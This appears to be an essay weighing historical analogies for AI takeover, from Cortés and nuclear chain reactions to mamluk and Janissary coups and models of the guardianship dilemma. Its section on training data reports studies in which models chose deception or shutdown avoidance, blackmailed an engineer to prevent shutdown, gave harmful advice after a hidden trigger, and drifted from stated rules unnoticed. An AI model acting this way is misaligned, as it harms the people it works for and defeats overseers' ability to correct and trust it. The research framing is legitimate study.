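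Several readers, including Barnett, objected that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long history books. Afonso is Kokotajlo's best evidence because he succeeded without an epidemic. But Afonso only had to hold ports, so his success doesn't show that 500 men could have conquered millions of healthy Aztecs.

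Historians such as Matthew Restall also object to the picture of a small force defeating an empire. At the final siege, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 1 percent of his army. The people of Tlaxcala and other cities were fighting their own war against Aztec rule. They later lost the benefits of their victory when the Spanish broke the treaties they had made with them.

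If divisions among the defenders were the main cause, the analogy applies quite well to AI. Rival companies and governments already want AI's help against one another, and an AI could help whichever side gave it more freedom. The analogy is weaker if the conquerors' experience mattered most, because no AI has ever conquered a country. Kokotajlo can only suggest that greater intelligence might make up for that lack of experience.

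The comparison should also include failed conquests, which Barnett would want to count. Kokotajlo says there were not many. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513. These failures make any single attempt look less likely to succeed, though they don't refute Kokotajlo, who claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible.

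The conquests are relevant to speed as well as level. Europe's advantage in weapons had built up over centuries, but the Aztecs had only two years to respond to it. Defenders who had longer often did better. A few years after Pizarro arrived, the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, although he failed to retake his capital. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses and kept much of their land independent for centuries. If Spanish traders had visited Mexico for fifty years before Cortés, the Aztecs might have had horses, steel and a much better idea of what the Spanish wanted.

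### The first farmers and the first factories

The economist Robin Hanson draws a more reassuring lesson from history. *Tracing the steps*, an essay about his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, summarises the disagreement. Yudkowsky feared that "a brain in a box in a basement" might improve itself until it could outcompete the rest of the world. Hanson replied that progress had become roughly ten times faster on three occasions, with the arrival of language, farming and industry. The places that industrialised first gained some advantage but did not take over the world.

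Hanson's cases would be good evidence about AI if the same things that held back the first farmers and manufacturers also held back AI companies. The first farmers could not keep their methods secret from neighbours who could see their fields, and their numbers grew only as fast as they could raise children. Early factories depended on foreign raw materials and foreign customers. An AI company can keep its methods secret for a while and copy a trained system in hours, but it also depends on other companies for chips, and its rivals are often only months behind. Hanson's cases therefore give some reason to doubt that faster growth would put one company or one AI in charge of everyone.

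These historical analogies are less reassuring about AI systems as a group. No single village of farmers conquered the world, but farmers eventually drove hunter-gatherers from most of the good land. Similarly, no single industrial country conquered the world, but by 1914 a handful of them ruled much of it. If AI systems correspond to the farmers and humans to the hunter-gatherers, competition among the AI systems would not protect people. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and hunter-gatherers still lost their way of life, so the danger to them came from the farmers' level of capability rather than the speed of its growth.

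*Tracing the steps* also shows how easily a doubt about one kind of takeover can become a doubt about all of them. It estimates a 5 percent chance of an intelligence explosion in one place, a 20 percent chance that this would lead to an AI takeover, and a 10 percent chance that a takeover would be disastrous, which multiply to a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. A commenter objected that if one explosion can happen, several can, and that AI could cause a disaster by other routes. On the essay's figures, each explosion would have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, so ten independent explosions would have about an 18 percent chance of causing at least one.

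### Chain reactions

Nuclear weapons are a standard example of a dangerous technology that arrived suddenly. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about four tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The jump was so large because of a chain reaction, in which a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, but grows exponentially if it causes more than one.

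Good's intelligence explosion has a similar threshold, at which each improvement in AI leads to at least one more of the same size. AI may therefore have the kind of threshold that made nuclear explosions so abrupt, but nobody has measured it well, and Naam estimates that AI is still far below it.

A chain reaction can also grow slowly. In a nuclear reactor, more than 99 percent of the neutrons appear almost instantly, and the rest come out over the following seconds and minutes. Operators keep the reactor so close to the threshold that the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so the operators have time to adjust it. In a bomb, the instant neutrons are enough to make the reaction grow, and the explosion is over in about a millionth of a second. Both devices use the same process, but people can control it only when it grows slowly.

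Nuclear reactors provide the best argument from physics for worrying about speed. Making chips and training large models might slow AI progress as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction, unless AI researchers find ways to improve AI without waiting for new chips or large training runs.

The sudden jump to nuclear weapons looks less decisive in light of what happened after 1945. For four years the United States was the only country that had them, and it did not conquer the world. It had very few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want a war of conquest. A bomb also has no aims of its own, so the analogy can illustrate how people might misuse AI but not how an AI might turn against them.

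Nuclear weapons remained dangerous after the technology stopped improving so quickly. Countries could still destroy one another's cities with weapons designed decades ago. Nuclear history therefore also supports the view that a high level of capability stays dangerous for as long as it exists.

### Why a good story is not evidence

Historians can argue about why the Aztecs lost because the defeat happened, whereas a novelist chooses who wins. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky warned against forgetting this difference. When he mentioned very intelligent AI, people often asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They treated the film's events as if they had really occurred somewhere, perhaps on another planet, though they didn't think the film was a prophecy.

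A writer also has to choose a single future and fill it with details, even when an honest forecaster would admit to not knowing. Each detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent events, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all ten is only about 11 percent. The need to entertain distorts the choice further. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films almost never show humanity suddenly going extinct without a fight, because nobody would enjoy watching it.

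Yudkowsky admits making the mistake himself. Someone cited a character from Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that connecting brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person's abilities.

Wei Dai's reply, *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), accepts that stories provide little evidence but argues that they can provide insight. A story can make readers aware of a possibility they had never considered but should take seriously. This helps because people, unlike a perfect reasoner, lack the time and imagination to think of every possibility themselves.

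Two very short stories show both the use and the danger of fictional analogies. *Tracing the steps* imagines someone dropping a computer disk containing an advanced AI on the savannah 50,000 years ago. Whoever finds the shiny object trades it for an animal skin, and nothing else happens. A commenter on Dai's essay imagines sending a computer running a superintelligence back to the 1940s. The superintelligence has no other computers to hack, but it persuades people to help it, designs weapons for a government and eventually takes over. Each writer chose a setting that produced the desired conclusion, so neither story is evidence. Together they raise the useful question of how much equipment and human help an AI would need before its intelligence gave it power.

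### Servants that rebel and servants that obey

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory sells artificial workers worldwide, and over about ten years they take over most human work. Governments arm them as soldiers, and people stop having children. The robots then revolt and kill everyone except one man.

In Čapek's play R.U.R., humanity has plenty of time before the robots revolt, and by then people depend on them for almost everything. The plot therefore fits the fear of a high level of capability better than the fear of fast growth. But the revolt also depends on a motive. A scientist secretly makes some of the robots more like humans, and they come to resent their masters as people might. A real AI might never feel resentment, and would not need it to seize power. We can learn more about when servants turn on their masters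 from real slave revolts and slave soldiers than from a play.

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. The broom never rebels; it just keeps fetching water. When the apprentice chops it in two, both halves carry on and the house floods faster, until the sorcerer comes home and stops them. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the tale in 1960 to warn that people may not know when to switch off a machine that works faster than they can follow.

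If the broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" had fetched one bucket a day, the sorcerer would have been back long before the flood. So the story is about speed, but mostly how fast the broom works, which is part of its capability level. Only the blow with the axe, which doubles the number of brooms, resembles rapid growth in capability. In the story, someone more powerful than the broom also returns in time, and people may have no such rescuer from a superintelligence.

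In Jewish legend, golems are clay servants brought to life by holy words. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows a little every day. Its owner can turn it back into clay by rubbing out one letter of the word on its forehead, but one owner waits until the golem is too tall for him to reach. He orders it to take off his boots so that it has to bend down. When he rubs out the letter, the clay collapses and crushes him.

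The golem obeys to the end, and its owner's safeguard works until the golem reaches a certain height. If it had grown half as fast, he would have had twice as long to act, but he would have lost control at the same height. The danger in the legend therefore comes from level, as in the case for capability thresholds. But a threshold in height is easier to see than one in AI capability, which developers can't measure so simply.

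Vinge, by contrast, assumes a very fast takeoff in his fiction. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people come out of suspended animation to find that the rest of humanity vanished during a period of accelerating progress. Those who entered suspended animation only a few years later than others have far better technology. Vinge never settles what happened to everyone else. According to *Tracing the steps*, the "singularity" originally meant the point beyond which Vinge could no longer model the future, because minds more intelligent than humans would be shaping it.

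That is a good reason for a novelist to leave the event out of the book, but it isn't evidence of how fast it would happen. A writer would find it just as hard to describe the thoughts of a superintelligence that took two centuries to develop. The difficulty comes from the level of intelligence, and Vinge added the speed separately.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) retells a 1964 fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. A mechanical king called Murdas fears betrayal so much that he has his ministers, court and family killed. Still afraid, he extends his own machinery into every corner of the capital, until he and the city are one machine and nobody is left to betray him. But when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to plot against him.

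The fable has little to do with speed. It assumes that a sufficiently large machine will develop parts with aims of their own, which Lem could stipulate because he was writing fiction. Gunitsky's argument about real dictators doesn't require this assumption. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that rulers who replace disloyal officials with AI will come to depend on the few engineers who run it, whose work the rulers can't check. These rulers would repeat Murdas's mistake of removing the people they distrust while still needing to trust someone. But the disloyalty would come from humans, as it did with the palace guards of earlier rulers.

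### When AI learns from the stories

Fiction might influence AI even if it is worthless as evidence, because language models learn from text that includes stories about murderous machines. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that training a model on predictions that AI will have bad goals could make it more likely to adopt such goals. He was quoted in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* calling the problem "pretty hypothetical". If he is right, this would change AI systems' goals regardless of how capable they are or how fast their capabilities grow.

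Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the models chose the misaligned action at very different rates:

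- 45 percent after training on ordinary web text
- 51 percent when about 1 percent of the text consisted of extra documents about AI behaving badly
- 31 percent when the researchers had removed most discussion of AI
- 9 percent when about 1 percent of the text consisted of extra documents about AI behaving well

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is much weaker evidence than the fall to 9. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the bad examples made no difference and the good ones cut the rate from 40 percent to 6. When the researchers added the bad examples only at the very end of this initial training, the rate on the main questions rose to nearly three-quarters.

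All the models then went through the same further training to become useful chatbots. The model that had seen good examples still behaved best, but the one that had seen bad examples throughout its initial training now behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Learning about bad behaviour may have made it easier for the later training to discourage that behaviour.

The extra documents included research papers, news articles and film summaries as well as science fiction. Stories alone did much worse. In one experiment, the researchers added friendly AI characters to old novels, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They suggest this helped less because so much of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters.

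OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI and a third on neither. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier study. In most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

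In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a test in which an AI can try to prevent its own shutdown by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. They suspected that Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI character to act, an expectation most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

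The Anthropic team then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The stories account for only part of this drop. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

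The companies' results may differ because Anthropic's stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. Anthropic also found that the effect of the constitution documents survived further training, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training.

A model can also learn harmful behavior from stories that contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with insults.

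In further experiments, the model copied helpful characters more than rude or dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like the assistant it had already learned to be. If the same is true of fictional machines, a courteous ship's computer that betrays its crew might influence a chatbot more than an openly hostile robot would.

Later training can easily undo what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about an imaginary trading company whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules even when this costs them money. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured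 profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It could still state the rules, and its answers favoured them over profit about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would not have noticed the change.

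## When have powerful subordinates overthrown their masters?

A thousand years ago, rulers were already training subordinates to be loyal. They needed people to guard the palace and fight their wars, and anyone strong enough to do that could also turn on them. The most complete takeover by such servants happened in Egypt in 1250, when slave soldiers called mamluks (Arabic for "owned") killed the sultan and founded a regime that lasted until 1517.

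### Soldiers bought as boys

From the ninth century to the nineteenth, Muslim rulers from Spain to Bengal bought slaves to serve as professional soldiers. The historian Daniel Pipes explains in *Military Slaves* that buyers preferred boys of about twelve but accepted them as old as seventeen. A twelve-year-old from the Central Asian steppe had already learned to fight as his own people did but was young enough to form new loyalties. Buyers also wanted foreigners. A foreign boy had no relatives nearby and usually didn't speak the local language, so he depended entirely on his master and the other slaves in the household.

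Training took five to eight years. The boys converted to Islam, practised fighting through games, contests and hunts, and learned the manners of their new country. The cleverest also prepared for government work. After training, the boys joined the army as full-time soldiers and could rise to command it. An owner could force an ordinary slave to dig or carry water, but Pipes points out that military slaves had so much responsibility and freedom of action that their owners had to persuade them instead. Military slaves gained wealth and power that many free men envied.

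This training made the slave soldiers loyal to both their master and one another. These loyalties rarely conflicted while the master lived. When he died, his heir inherited the soldiers but had not raised them, so their strongest remaining loyalty was to one another.

### Al-Salih Ayyub's army

The Ayyubids, the family of the sultan Saladin, ruled Egypt in the early thirteenth century and quarrelled constantly among themselves over it and Syria. *The Enigma of the Baḥrīyah* (Lev, 2023) uses chronicles of the time to trace the career of one of them, al-Salih Ayyub. In 1230, while his father the sultan was in Syria, al-Salih bought 1,000 mamluks according to one chronicler and 400 according to another. The mother of a rival son wrote to warn the sultan that al-Salih meant to seize the country, and the sultan disinherited and exiled him.

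Al-Salih went on buying mamluks, though they were not especially loyal. Shortly before he gained Egypt, his army fell apart, most of his mamluks deserted him, and he spent seven months in prison. Then in 1240, mamluks who had belonged to his dead uncle joined several palace commanders in overthrowing his brother, and they invited al-Salih to Cairo to take the throne. He soon arrested their leaders, whom he didn't trust, and gave the income from their land to his own mamluks. By 1241 most of his senior commanders came from his own slave corps.

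Lev finds it puzzling that al-Salih still relied on mamluks after so many had abandoned him. A later chronicler wrote that he did so because his free troops had betrayed him too. Al-Salih also founded a new mamluk regiment, the Bahriyya. Some medieval writers claimed that it made up most of the army, but Lev thinks it was small and not very united.

The Bahriyya was at most ten years old when it killed al-Salih's son, but the Ayyubids had relied on mamluks for much longer. Al-Salih's father had already given his own mamluks the lands of disloyal commanders in 1221. Pipes assumes that slave soldiers need at least thirty years to become politically powerful, because a recruit who trains at fifteen reaches high office at about 45. This assumption roughly fits Egypt when counting from the start of the slave-soldier system rather than the founding of the Bahriyya.

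### The killing of Turanshah

In 1249 King Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. Al-Salih died that November, and his widow, a former slave called Shajar al-Durr, helped hide his death while messengers fetched his son Turanshah from the upper Tigris. In February 1250 French cavalry broke into the town of al-Mansura, scattered through its streets and died there. Ibn Wasil, the main chronicler of these events, credited the mamluks with the victory. Lev doubts this because no other source confirms it and the story helps justify what the mamluks did next. In April the Egyptians captured Louis.

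Turanshah should now have been secure, but he offended almost everyone he needed, according to El-Merheb's *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate* (2024). He gave high offices to followers from his old province. He broke a promise to give Alexandria to Aqtay, the leader of the Bahriyya, and dismissed Husam al-Din, his father's most trusted commander. He wrote threatening letters to Shajar al-Durr demanding money and jewels. People said that when he was drunk he sliced the tops off candles with his sword and shouted that he would do the same to the Bahriyya.

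On 2 May, after a banquet, a mamluk named Baybars struck the sultan with a sword, wounded him slightly and ran away. Turanshah publicly blamed the Bahriyya. They now expected to die if he lived, so they chased him into a wooden tower and threatened to burn it down. Other troops were camped nearby. When Husam al-Din set out with his cavalry, the mamluks told him that the sultan was already dead and that fighting would only cause civil war. They also threatened the sultan's musicians, who were beating drums to call out the elite troops. Turanshah came down, offered Aqtay whatever he wanted, and then ran for the Nile, where Baybars killed him.

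In another chronicle, 23 conspirators, including some powerful men outside the Bahriyya, planned the killing, and sergeants calmed the ordinary soldiers by telling them it was for the best. El-Merheb thinks a joint coup is plausible, partly because the winners agreed so quickly on how to share power. Husam al-Din was also Ibn Wasil's friend and patron, so the chronicler had a reason to make the sultan look impossible and the commander look helpless. In either version, the rest of the Egyptian army stood by, so the mamluks did not have to defeat it.

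### A regime of former slaves

The new rulers kept up an appearance of continuity. Shajar al-Durr reigned for three months and then married Aybak, one of al-Salih's mamluks, who became sultan alongside a six-year-old Ayyubid prince. The winners soon began killing one another. Aqtay was killed in 1254. Shajar al-Durr had Aybak murdered in 1257 and was killed for it. In 1260 Qutuz, a former mamluk of Aybak's, led the army that defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut. Baybars then conspired to kill Qutuz and took the throne.

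The regime lasted because the mamluks had taken control of their own recruitment. They bought boys from Central Asia and the Black Sea region, trained them and eventually handed power to them. Their own sons, who were born free, could not normally become mamluks, although some sultans left the throne to a son. The system survived even though Egypt had 47 sultans in 267 years, an average reign of less than six years. The regime fell in 1517 to the Ottomans, whose army also had slave soldiers, but mamluks continued to dominate Egyptian politics until 1811, when the governor Muhammad Ali had their leaders massacred.

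### Guards who chose the ruler

Four centuries before Turanshah's death, Turkish soldiers had killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in much the same way. His father, al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833, had spent years collecting Turkish troops, many of them slaves, and moved his capital from Baghdad to Samarra partly to keep them away from hostile townspeople. Al-Mutawakkil tried to weaken them by having one leading commander killed, recruiting other troops and, in 861, ordering the seizure of another commander's estates. That December Turkish officers killed him, probably with his eldest son's knowledge. Soldiers killed three more caliphs over the next nine years, but no Turkish commander took the title, because people expected the caliph to come from the Abbasid family.

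The Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors, consisted of well-paid free men. From AD 23 most of them lived in a single camp at the edge of Rome, where they were the strongest force near the emperor. In 193 they murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline them, and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the much stronger army of the Danube frontier, dismissed the whole guard and replaced it with his own soldiers.

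The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultans' elite infantry, drawn at first mostly from Christian boys whom officials took from their families and raised as Muslims. In 1622 the seventeen-year-old sultan Osman II blamed them for a failed campaign against Poland. When he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, they suspected he really meant to raise a new army in the provinces. They rebelled, put his uncle back on the throne and killed Osman. In 1807 rebels with Janissary support overthrew Selim III, who had actually built a modern rival army.

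Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, waited eighteen years before he challenged the Janissaries. He won over the artillery and the religious scholars, and put his own supporters in senior Janissary posts. He also had no adult male relative whom rebels could make sultan in his place. When the Janissaries rose in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks. Thousands of Janissaries died, and he abolished the corps.

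Al-Mutawakkil, Pertinax, Osman and Turanshah all threatened their guards' position before they had a force that could defeat them, whereas Severus and Mahmud had one ready first. But unsuccessful purges are more famous than successful ones. In 1227 al-Salih's father arrested ten commanders of an older mamluk regiment whom he suspected of disloyalty, and few people have heard of it because nothing dramatic followed.

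### Revolts from outside the palace

Most slaves had no weapons and never came near a ruler. Pipes observes that their revolts could bring down governments but did not keep slaves in power for long. The main exception is Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue. It had about half a million enslaved people and only some 30,000 to 40,000 white colonists, who controlled nearly all the guns. In August 1791, leaders from many plantations met to plan a revolt. They included drivers and coachmen, who could travel more freely than field workers. Within weeks the rebels had burned hundreds of plantations.

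War between the European powers then helped the rebels. Spain armed many of them in 1793. French officials in the colony desperately needed soldiers to fight Spain and Britain, so they abolished slavery there that year. The rebel general Toussaint Louverture later joined the French side. When Napoleon sent an army to regain full control in 1802, it faced experienced troops. Yellow fever killed most of the French soldiers, and a new war with Britain cut off their reinforcements. Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

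In 73 BC Spartacus and about seventy other gladiators escaped from a school at Capua, armed with kitchen tools. Tens of thousands of slaves joined them, and they beat several Roman armies, mostly with weapons they had captured or made. But Rome could keep raising legions. Pirates who had agreed to carry the rebels to Sicily took the payment and left without them. In 71 BC the Roman commander Crassus destroyed the rebel army and crucified 6,000 prisoners.

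In India in 1857, by contrast, the rebels began with weapons and training. The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, had roughly five Indian soldiers for every British one. Most of the infantry regiments in its Bengal army mutinied or had to give up their weapons. The rebels chose the Mughal emperor as their figurehead but never formed a joint command. The Company's two other armies mostly stayed loyal, Sikh and Gurkha troops fought for the British, and reinforcements arrived by sea. After winning, Britain raised the proportion of British soldiers and kept most of the artillery in British hands.

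| Case | Who held the weapons | Could the rulers do without them? | How they coordinated | Outside help | Growth of their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1250: success | Mamluks and free troops | Not easily in wartime | Shared training and regiment | Free commanders stood aside | Decades, in a new regiment |
| Samarra, 861: success | Mainly the guard | Not yet; the caliph was recruiting others | A few officers in one city | Probably the caliph's son | About 45 years |
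| Praetorians, 193: brief success | The guard in Rome, stronger legions elsewhere | Yes, once legions arrived | One camp | None | Two centuries |
| Janissaries, 1622: success | Janissaries and palace cavalry | Not yet | Barracks in the capital | Palace cavalry | More than two centuries |
| Janissaries, 1826: failure | Janissaries, but the sultan had artillery | Yes | Barracks in the capital | Little | Long established |
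| Haiti, 1791–1804: success | At first the colonists | Not as workers | Meetings between plantations | Spain, then France's wars | Numbers over a century, an army within a few years |
| Spartacus, 73–71 BC: failure | Rome, until the rebels captured some | Yes | One large army that sometimes split | None | Months |
| India, 1857: failure | Mostly Indian soldiers | Yes, with loyal troops and reinforcements | Regiment by regiment | Some Indian princes | About a century |

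Slow growth did little to protect most of these rulers. The guards in Egypt, Samarra, Rome and Istanbul became important over a generation or more, while rulers kept giving them money, land and offices because they needed their help. Spartacus gained power fastest, but he failed because Rome had far greater reserves. Mahmud II did use the time well, but only after the Janissaries had overthrown or killed several of his predecessors. These cases therefore better fit the view that the danger comes from how much power subordinates have than the view that it comes from how fast they gain it. They are a poor test of the second view, though, because hardly any subordinates in history became stronger than their rulers within a year or two.

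### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler, while an army too weak for a coup may be too weak to stop an invasion. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a simple mathematical model to argue against the usual conclusion that rulers with dangerous enemies run the greatest risk of a coup because they have to build strong armies.

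In the model, a ruler gives a general some resources, and the general decides whether to attempt a coup. The army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by those resources. Its chance of winning any fight is its strength divided by the total strength of both sides. The ruler's personal guard has a strength of 1. After any coup attempt, whoever is in charge still has to face an outside enemy.

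Suppose the army's strength is 4, so a coup would succeed 80 percent of the time. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his current position is worth 0.5, and attempting a coup subtracts 0.1 from his payoff.

- **Against a weak enemy**, which the army would beat 80 percent of the time, staying loyal is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.54, so he rebels.
- **Against a strong enemy**, which the army would beat only 20 percent of the time, loyalty is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.06, so he stays loyal.

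A general gains little from seizing a state that an enemy is about to destroy. In this example, the general becomes loyal once the enemy's strength reaches 8, twice that of the army. The ruler can also secure loyalty by making the general's position more valuable. If it were worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, he would stay loyal however weak the enemy was. McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country was at war or in a crisis.

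In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coups happen if the ruler knows how strong the enemy is. The ruler gives the general the largest army that won't tempt him into a coup, even if it is too weak to face the enemy. Coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a strong enemy will build a large army, and if the enemy turns out to be weak, the general can use that army for a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from uncertainty about outside threats, not from the threats themselves.

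The events of 1250 partly fit this model. The mamluks fought for the dynasty while the French were advancing and killed Sultan Turanshah within weeks of capturing the French king, when the enemy was at its weakest. But Turanshah had also left them nothing to gain from loyalty. If a general expects the ruler to kill him, his present position is worth nothing, and in the example above a coup becomes the better choice even when the enemy is strong. McMahon and Slantchev's model treats the general's position as fixed and known to both sides, so it leaves out the mutual suspicion that seems to have set off so many of these revolts.

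It also leaves out soldiers who do nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler by refusing to put down a popular uprising or rebellion, as well as by staging a coup. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has less reason to save the old regime. Husam al-Din made a similar choice, though he faced a coup rather than an uprising. He let the sultan die, and the new rulers then offered him a high post.

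### Loyalty and competence

A ruler might try to escape the dilemma by appointing loyal but incompetent subordinates. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. In their model, a dictator relies on a minister, or vizier, to deal with an enemy. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the enemy is, and therefore when he would gain from betrayal. A less competent one is less likely to betray the dictator and also costs less to keep loyal. But the dictator still won't choose a complete fool, who would waste money because he couldn't tell a weak enemy from a strong one.

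McMahon and Slantchev disagree. They argue that a ruler pays for soldiers and weapons but not for competence, so a ruler worried about a coup should appoint the best general available and give him a smaller army. This would be as safe as giving a bad general a large army, and it would cost less.

This holds in Egorov and Sonin's model because competence and resources are interchangeable, so a general who is twice as good with half the troops is exactly as dangerous as before. Real skills may not work that way. Someone who is brilliant at winning over other officers may be only an average battlefield commander, and halving his troops would harm the country's defence more than his chances in a plot. Their argument is more convincing for that kind of talent.

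Turanshah's appointments show another drawback of choosing people for their loyalty. The experienced men he replaced stayed in the camp with their soldiers, and now had a grievance against him. When the Bahriyya attacked, his appointees could not save him.

### Why soldiers join a coup

Both models treat the army as one person. A real plotter has to persuade many officers, most of whom would be safest on the winning side. In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing.

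A coup can succeed even when every commander prefers the present ruler. Suppose there are ten equally strong regiments and a coup needs six. If each commander believes that the other nine will join, each will join too, and the ruler will fall. If each believes that the others will stay loyal, the coup will quickly fail. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which Australian Outlook notes that Singh calls "making a fact". This is why they so often seize radio stations. The mamluks used the same tactic when they told Husam al-Din that a sultan who was still alive had died.

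The failed Soviet coup of 1991 shows how much these beliefs matter. As *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarizes Singh's argument, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became so unsure of their soldiers that they called off their attack on the parliament.

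Orbach accepts most of this theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Once the radio announced that he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim the army's support. In Japan in February 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo, with sympathy from some senior generals, until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. Turkish plotters seized a major television station in 2016, but the president addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

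These examples change the theory less than Orbach suggests. Officers were still trying to guess what other officers would do. Ideology mattered because they knew their colleagues worshipped the emperor or admired Hitler. The Turkish case is a stronger objection, because civilians physically obstructed the soldiers.

### How often coups succeed

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. In 229 of them (48 percent), the plotters removed the ruler and held power for at least ten days. Powell and Thyne, whose dataset many researchers use, count a coup as successful after only seven days and find a similar success rate.

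Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and heads of the armed forces, succeeded in 76 percent of their coup attempts, compared with 29 percent for other officers. Elite officers can coordinate more easily because they know the people who matter and can make victory look certain. They may also be better at choosing when to act.

Counting plots that were never carried out lowers the success rate of coups. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. That means 54 percent of attempts succeeded, but only 41 percent of all recorded plots. The true success rate for all plots must be lower still, since nobody can count the ones that officers discussed once and dropped.

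These percentages describe only people who had already decided to try, often because they expected to win, so they don't measure the chance that a powerful army will revolt. Since 1950 there have been about 490 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years, or roughly one per country every 25 years. They are very unevenly spread. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reports Singh's count that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, compared with half of those in Asia.

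### Why many never revolt

Pipes lists seventeen Muslim dynasties chosen for their importance, not for how they ended, which makes the list a useful check on the famous takeovers. Sixteen of them used slave soldiers, including the Mamluk regime itself. Of the other fifteen, Pipes describes only the Ayyubids as losing the throne to their own slave soldiers. In several, including the Almohads of North Africa and the Hafsids of Tunis, slave soldiers had only a moderate or minor role. The Safavids of Iran used slave soldiers to balance the tribal troops who had brought the dynasty to power, and the slave soldiers served until it fell.

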